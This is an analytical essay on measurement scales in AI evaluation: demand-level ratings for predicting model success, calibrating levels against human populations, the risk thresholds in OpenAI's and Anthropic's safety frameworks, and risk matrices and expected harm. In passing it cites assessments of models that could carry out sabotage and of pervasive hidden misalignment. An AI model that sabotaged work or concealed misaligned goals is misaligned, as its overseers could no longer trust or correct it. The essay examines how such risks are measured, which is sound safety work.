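In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve of success rate against demand level. This area is close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time when the curve starts near 100 per cent. If one model succeeds more often than another at every level, it has the larger area however the levels are spaced. If the curves cross, which model has the higher ability can depend on the spacing, as can which of two systems has the higher average harm score.

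### Predicting success on new tasks

The demand levels also help predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that use the text of the question. The table gives the chance that each program assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

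| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged word meanings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Predictions based on the demand levels were no more accurate on familiar tasks but lost less accuracy on new ones. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

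These results are good evidence that the levels capture something about difficulty, but they provide almost no evidence about the spacing between levels. A decision tree uses thresholds, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above level 3. If the designers renumbered the levels 0, 1, 2, 10, 50 and 51, the tree could use a threshold of 10 instead and make the same prediction.

### The claim of a ratio scale

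Zhou and colleagues criticise item response theory because its estimates can change whenever researchers add new systems or benchmarks. They call their own scale "absolute", and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same rubrics to study models' propensities, also refers to "absolute demand scales". Here "absolute" means that a model's value doesn't depend on other models, not that the scale is absolute in Suppes and Zinnes's sense, which would rule out any transformation of the numbers.

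Zhou and colleagues claim that their demand levels form a ratio scale. They accept that an interval scale makes sense for people, since nobody has zero ability, but argue that AI has a natural zero because a system can have no computing power. They would like to say that a task at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They acknowledge that the rubrics only put tasks in order, but note that researchers commonly treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. They add that they interpret the levels as more than ranks, but only observations or a definition, not an interpretation, can rule out other numberings.

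They also offer a definition, in which doubling the demand halves the log odds of success. This conflicts with the curve they fit, which has the form

log odds = a(θ − d),

where θ is ability and d is demand. With θ = 4 and a = 1, moving from level 1 to level 2 lowers the log odds from 3 to 2, not to 1.5. And if doubling the demand always halved the log odds, they would never reach zero, so no model would have a level at which it succeeded half the time. Zhou and colleagues may have meant that the odds halve, as they would if the odds were θ/d. That rule does give even odds when demand equals ability, but it describes a different curve from the one they fit.

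A later report with some of the same authors, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), converts level d into a difficulty of e^d. A level-4 task is then about 7.4 times as difficult as a level-2 task, whereas on Zhou and colleagues' reading it is twice as demanding. Both groups describe their quantities as ratio-scaled. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the geometric spacing, and that results from a single model can't determine the factor between levels.

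Zhou and colleagues' more testable proposal is to tie each level to the share of people who can solve its questions. They noticed that this share seemed to fall about tenfold with each step from primary-school to secondary-school to university knowledge questions, so roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could solve a question at level l. They then used this as a rule of thumb for every dimension.

### Calibrating the levels against everyone alive

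*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tests the rule of thumb. Its reference population is everyone alive, including babies and people with cognitive decline, because the human baselines in AI research often come from small, easily recruited groups. No test has sampled that population, so the researchers start from five sources with published success rates, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public reasoning tests in ICAR, and a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study.

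A language model estimates the world's success rate on each question. In one PISA question, for example, pupils use a formula to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 per cent of the 15-year-olds succeeded. The prompt contains the question, this rate and a description of the pupils, with instructions to estimate what share of all people would succeed under similar conditions, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and how much people forget.

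If p is the estimated share, the level is

L = −log_B(p),

where the base B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that 10 per cent of people can answer is at level 1, and a question that 1 per cent can answer is at level 2.

This definition sets level 0 at a question everyone can answer, which differs from the zero in Zhou and colleagues' version. The same two questions are at levels 1 and 2 under this definition and at levels 2 and 3 under Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb. They are one level apart in both versions, but the second question's level is twice the first's under this definition and only 1.5 times under the rule of thumb. The choice of zero therefore affects claims such as "twice the demand" but not claims about differences between levels.

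Even with the zero fixed, it isn't clear what doubling a level would mean. If 90 per cent of people fail each of two unrelated tasks, passing both is as rare as passing one task at level 2, so the levels add up. But people who can solve one logic puzzle can usually solve another of the same difficulty, so solving both may be hardly rarer than solving one. Zhou and colleagues argue that putting ten simple additions in one exercise doesn't increase its demand for quantitative reasoning.

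### Checking the estimates

The researchers checked their method by giving language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asking for the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, the five models' average errors were between 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points. The models' adjustments helped, since using the subgroup's rate unchanged gave an error of 6.8 points.

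On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the five models' estimates were off by 12.1 to 16.4 points and the subgroup's unadjusted rate was off by 12.9, so three of the models did worse than making no adjustment. The best model's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. When the researchers grouped countries by how well the method worked, the average correlation was about 0.59 in a group dominated by Western and English-speaking countries and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia.

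The researchers reply that the method's unreliability is systematic, increasing with cultural distance, and they recommend calibration that accounts for context. That is a reasonable way to improve the method, but most people live outside the countries where it worked best. The check also covers only people who took the tests, while the calibration has to extend to people who never would. Estimates for that wider population vary widely between language models. On ICAR, one model's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' rates by 17 points on average, and another's by 34.

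### One level on different dimensions

The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much rarer success becomes with each level of the rubrics, which a language model had applied to the test questions. In the next table, I assume that 20 per cent of people succeed at some starting level.

| Dimension | Fitted base | Share succeeding one level up | Levels for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|---|
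| Zhou and colleagues' rule | 10 | 2% | 1 |
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | 0.6% | 0.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 4% | 1.4 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 11% | 4.2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 16% | 10 |

Moving up one level in knowledge makes success about five times rarer, while moving up one level in reasoning makes it less than twice as rare. Success at understanding other minds became more common at higher levels, probably because few questions tested those levels.

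The researchers propose to convert each dimension with its own base, to move some levels and to write harder questions. Converting would make the average step equal across dimensions, but the steps within a dimension may still be unequal. They fitted a straight line through the average rarity at each level, and for reasoning the line accounted for only 57 per cent of the variation between levels. Guessing may also have lowered some bases, because ICAR's questions are multiple-choice and lucky guesses could make it seem that almost as many people can solve a much harder question as an easier one.

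Claims about what AI is best at depend on whether levels match across dimensions. Prunty and colleagues say that they don't assume level 4 on one capability is equivalent to level 4 on another, or that levels correspond to fixed shares of the population. Yet they conclude from the profiles of six AI systems that knowledge and language are strengths, while planning and reasoning about objects are weaknesses. The average log capability was 5.6 for factual memory and 0.3 for keeping track of objects, but spacing the levels of either rubric differently would change that gap. Comparing two systems on one capability is safer because it doesn't require levels to match across dimensions. On planning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37.

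### Equal rarity and equal ability

Even if the matching problem were solved and each level made success exactly ten times rarer, equal steps in rarity could still be unequal steps in ability. Height illustrates this because we can measure it without using rarity. If men's heights follow a normal curve with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, one man in 10 is taller than 184.0 cm, one in 100 is taller than 191.3 cm, one in 1,000 is taller than 196.6 cm, and one in 10,000 is taller than 201.0 cm. The steps are equal in rarity, but in height they are 7.3, 5.3 and 4.4 cm.

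Equal steps in rarity correspond to equal steps in an attribute only if the share of people above a given amount falls by the same factor with every added unit. To check this for reasoning ability, a researcher would already need a scale of reasoning with equal intervals, the same circularity De Luc faced with temperature. Without such a scale, the share of people who can do a task gives only the task's rank. The logarithm turns that rank into a convenient number, which is useful to an employer who wants to know how hard it would be to find someone to do the work.

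The researchers consider the choice of reference population relatively unimportant. They compare it to choosing the metre or the degree Celsius, since it only fixes the scale, and any group of people or AI systems can then be placed on it. The comparison would hold if changing the population changed only the zero and the unit. A possible counterexample is a case where ability follows a normal curve in the world's population, and graduates have the same spread but an average two standard deviations higher.

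| Task | Share of the world who succeed | Share of graduates who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10% | 76% |
| Middle | 1% | 37% |
| Hardest | 0.1% | 14% |

Among the world's population, success becomes rarer by the same factor at each of the two steps. Among graduates, it becomes 2.1 times rarer at the first step and 2.7 times rarer at the second, so the second step is about 1.4 times as large on the logarithmic scale. A model that progressed steadily on the world-population scale would therefore speed up on the graduate scale.

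Changing the population can also change which tasks rank as hardest. In the TIMSS data, the rank correlation between a country's success rates and those of the full sample averaged 0.79, so students in different countries found somewhat different questions hardest. The researchers note that large countries such as India and China could dominate a world average.

The human population also limits how far the scale can go. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding levels up to 10 and beyond as AI improves. By their rule of thumb, about eight people alive could do a task at level 10, and fewer than one could do a task at level 11. If nobody can do a task, the share of people who can is zero, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers could still order such tasks by how often AI models fail at them, but the scale would then depend on which models they tested.

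## Risk levels and risk matrices

AI companies also use levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model with a High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a model with a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

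### Levels defined by conditions

OpenAI defines the levels separately for three categories of capability.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
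| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Within each category the levels are in order, because Critical has a higher threshold than High. A model that goes from below High to Critical has risen two levels, but "two levels" has no fixed size. OpenAI could number the three positions 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 50. A model just below High needs little improvement to rise a level, while a much weaker model could improve a great deal and stay below High. The definitions also do not show that High in biology is as dangerous as High in cybersecurity.

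Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds without ranking them all on a single scale. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A more demanding one covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Another threshold, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, ranks neither above nor below these two.

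A rule that attaches safeguards to a threshold only requires the levels to be ordered. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High and while it develops one rated Critical. These requirements stay the same however the levels are numbered. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*). To apply the rule, OpenAI had to judge whether Astra met the threshold, but not how far past it Astra was.

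Setting a threshold takes more than ranking risk levels, because someone has to decide that the danger beyond it justifies the burden of the safeguards. OpenAI is reconsidering its own choices. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

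### Thresholds that mention a rate of progress

Two of the conditions appear to require comparing gaps. To decide whether AI has produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, OpenAI has to judge whether the new improvement is as large as an earlier one, such as the step from its o1 model to o3. Time is measured on a ratio scale, but that doesn't help OpenAI compare the two improvements.

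Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a similar condition. Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The second case requires "double the rate of progress", meaning two years of baseline progress in one year. If effective computing power (which combines more hardware with better algorithms) would otherwise have grown ninefold in a year, double the rate means about 81-fold growth (nine times nine).

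In principle, one could apply this definition using order alone. Suppose two companies start with equally capable models, and only one uses AI in its research. If the AI-using company's model after one year ranks equal to the other company's after two, the AI-using company has progressed twice as fast, whatever numbers are assigned to capability. But Anthropic has no such company to compare itself with, so it must estimate the baseline by extending a past trend, and that estimate depends on the scale's intervals.

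According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2, so the estimate alone can't show whether the rate of progress has doubled, and a different link function could move the whole interval. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

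METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated a day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects.

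### The share of work at each automation level

Anthropic also reports how much of its research is done by AI, one of three measurements it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

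The levels are ordinal, but the share of work at or above a level is a proportion, so 26 per cent is twice 13 per cent. As with harm scores, renumbering the levels could change the average level but not this share.

The rise in the share still doesn't show how much more automated the work became. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have brought a quarter of the work up to that level. The share also depends on what counts as a unit of work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal records, including Slack messages. If Anthropic counted tasks without weighting them by size, splitting one AI-led project into ten tasks would raise the share.

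### Multiplying the codes

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with categories of probability along one side and severity along the other. They often number the categories and multiply the two codes. For example, hazard X, with a probability code of 2 and a severity code of 5, scores 10, while hazard Y, with codes of 4 and 3, scores 12.

| Code for the highest severity | Score for X | Score for Y | Higher score |
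|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Y |
| 10 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 3 = 12 | X |

Both codings keep the severity categories in order, so the order alone can't determine which hazard deserves attention first. The ranking would not depend on the coding only if one hazard were at least as high as the other on both scales.

Codes may be unsuitable for multiplying even when the steps between them have a definite size. Suppose each step up means ten times the probability or ten times the deaths. Probability codes 2 and 4 stand for annual chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and severity codes 3 and 5 stand for 100 and 10,000 deaths. Risk X, with probability 2 and severity 5, and risk Y, with probability 4 and severity 3, then both have an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. Multiplying the codes gives 10 for X and 12 for Y, which wrongly ranks Y higher. Adding them gives 7 for both, which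 is correct because these codes are logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

Version 0.5 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (2025), proposed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, rates an AI agent on ten factors, including autonomy, memory and use of tools. Each factor is coded 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if fully present. The system adds these codes and averages the total with a conventional score for the severity of the security flaw. An agent with five partial factors gets 2.5 for this part, and an agent with two full factors gets 2. If "partial" counted as 0.3, the first agent would get 1.5 and rank below the second. To justify 0.5, OWASP would need evidence about how much each factor adds to the danger.

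### What a risk matrix can rank

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, examines a simpler use of matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The designer colours each cell instead of multiplying codes, for example green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox asks when the colours agree with a quantitative measure of risk, the probability of a harm times its severity.

He sets three conditions. Every hazard in a red cell must pose a greater risk than every hazard in a green one. A hazard whose probability and severity both gradually increase must not pass directly from green to red. Cells that cover roughly the same amounts of risk should have the same colour. In a matrix with at least three rows and three columns, these conditions require every cell in the lowest-probability column and the lowest-severity row to be green. They also rule out red in the next column and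 row, so a five-by-five matrix can have at most nine red cells.

Rare catastrophes show the reason most clearly. If the lowest category of probability extends down to zero, it includes almost impossible hazards, whose risk is close to zero however severe they would be. A red cell in that column would therefore contain some risks that are smaller than some in green cells. A designer who wants to colour rare catastrophes red must either accept such errors or set the bottom of the lowest category well above zero. This choice could determine the colour of AI catastrophes, because their probabilities are small on some estimates and substantial on others.

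Cox also gives an example in which every comparison between hazards with different ratings is wrong. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides both at 0.5. A hazard is low if both values are in the lower half and medium if only one is. If severe hazards are rarer, with probability equal to 0.75 minus severity, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one.

| Severity | Probability | Rating | Probability × severity |
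|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk above it. Using the matrix to choose between a low and a medium hazard would therefore be worse than tossing a coin. The example is artificial, but severe accidents are often rarer than minor ones.

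Matrices also put very different risks in the same cell. If a cell covers annual probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and death tolls from 10,000 to 100,000, expected deaths within it range from 10 to 1,000 a year. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. That figure depends on how the hazards are spread over the grid. It would be higher if they were concentrated in opposite corners, but most people could rank those hazards without a matrix.

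### Whether matrices help people judge

Defenders of risk matrices say they are mainly useful for organising judgement. A team filling in a grid has to list hazards, consider probability separately from severity and explain its disagreements. It might do this well even if the resulting scores are poor measures of risk. The team can also safely rank any hazard above another that is lower on both scales.

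This defence is plausible, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues later tested how well people understand matrices. In their two online experiments with 2,699 participants, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2022), matrices were not always better than text. Labels showing that categories had unequal widths helped people understand the matrix.

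Colours may also mislead people about the sizes of steps. Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, found preliminary evidence that people value a risk reduction more when it crosses a colour boundary. The effect seemed to be stronger among, or limited to, people who were good with numbers. Neither study tested the defenders' claim that matrices help teams discuss hazards better. But both suggest that designers should label the real ranges and be cautious with colours.

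### What expected harm requires

To compare hazards by expected harm, one needs the probability of each possible outcome and a severity scale with meaningful intervals. This is one case of Perrier's point that quantitative risk analysis requires variables of known scale type. If outcome i has probability qᵢ and severity dᵢ, the expected severity is

E = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ.

Replacing every severity d with ad + b, where a is positive, changes the expected severity E to aE + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The hazards keep their order, so an interval scale of severity is enough to rank them. Multiplying one probability by one severity also requires "no harm" to be scored as zero, because the product leaves out the outcome in which nothing happens.

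John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain an interval scale from choices among gambles in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with a proof added in 1947). They wrote about utility, the value a person places on outcomes, but the method works equally well for harms.

An outcome with no harm has a severity of 0, and the worst outcome, say a million deaths, has a severity of 1. The severity of any harm x in between is the probability p at which a person is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble with a chance p of the worst outcome and a chance 1 − p of no harm.

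The method works if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles, the comparisons are transitive, and for every harm some probability p makes the person indifferent. The fourth condition, independence, is that a preference for one gamble over another survives when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Independence lets us replace each harm in a gamble with its equivalent chance of the worst outcome. The whole gamble then becomes a single chance of the worst outcome, equal to the expected severity E, so the person prefers gambles with lower expected severity.

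Suppose another scale, e, also ranks all gambles correctly by expected severity. Since x is equivalent to the gamble that defines it,

e(x) = p × e(worst) + (1 − p) × e(none) = e(none) + [e(worst) − e(none)] × d(x).

This has the form ad + b, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. As in conjoint measurement, observations of order alone produce an interval scale.

### Deaths and dollars

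Deaths and dollars are measured on ratio scales, but severity need not be proportional to either. If a government is indifferent between 1,000 deaths for certain and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million deaths, it considers a million deaths 2,000 times as bad as 1,000, perhaps because they would also overwhelm hospitals and public order. The table compares two hazards, one with a 1 in 10 annual chance of killing 1,000 people and the other with a 1 in 12,000 annual chance of killing a million.

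| Measure | Frequent hazard | Rare hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 83 |
| Expected severity, with 1,000 deaths as the unit | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The frequent hazard has the higher expected death toll, but the government should be more concerned about the rare one. The same problem arises with financial losses, since losing $10 billion at once could bankrupt a company that would easily survive losing $10 million a year for several years.

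OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts either deaths and injuries or economic damage. Because a threshold can treat the two separately, the definition doesn't need an exchange rate between lives and dollars, which would be required to add them into a total expected harm.

People's actual choices don't always meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In a version of an example by Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility scale can represent both preferences, because together they violate independence. The conditions may still describe how people should choose, but then observing people's choices is not enough to construct the scale. The scale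 also depends on whose choices define it, since a company and the public it puts at risk could disagree about both the ranking of hazards and the spacing between them.

### Estimates for AI

Companies often describe expected harm from AI in words. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describe expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". They describe catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases have a clear order, but combining them requires numbers. If "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.4 per cent when "very unlikely" means 1 per cent, and 2 per cent when it means 5 per cent.

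In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for numerical probabilities. The median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

Multiplying these chances by 100,000 gives at least 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year, but the true figures could be far higher because the category has no upper limit. If one such epidemic in ten killed 100 million people and the rest killed 100,000 each, the higher chance would imply about 151,000 expected deaths a year. The fivefold increase depends less on such assumptions. If AI makes these epidemics more frequent without changing how severe they are, their expected harm rises fivefold on any severity scale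 where zero means no harm.

The probabilities themselves are very uncertain. In a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 per cent. Even if both groups agreed on how bad extinction would be, their estimates of its expected harm would differ by a factor of about eight.
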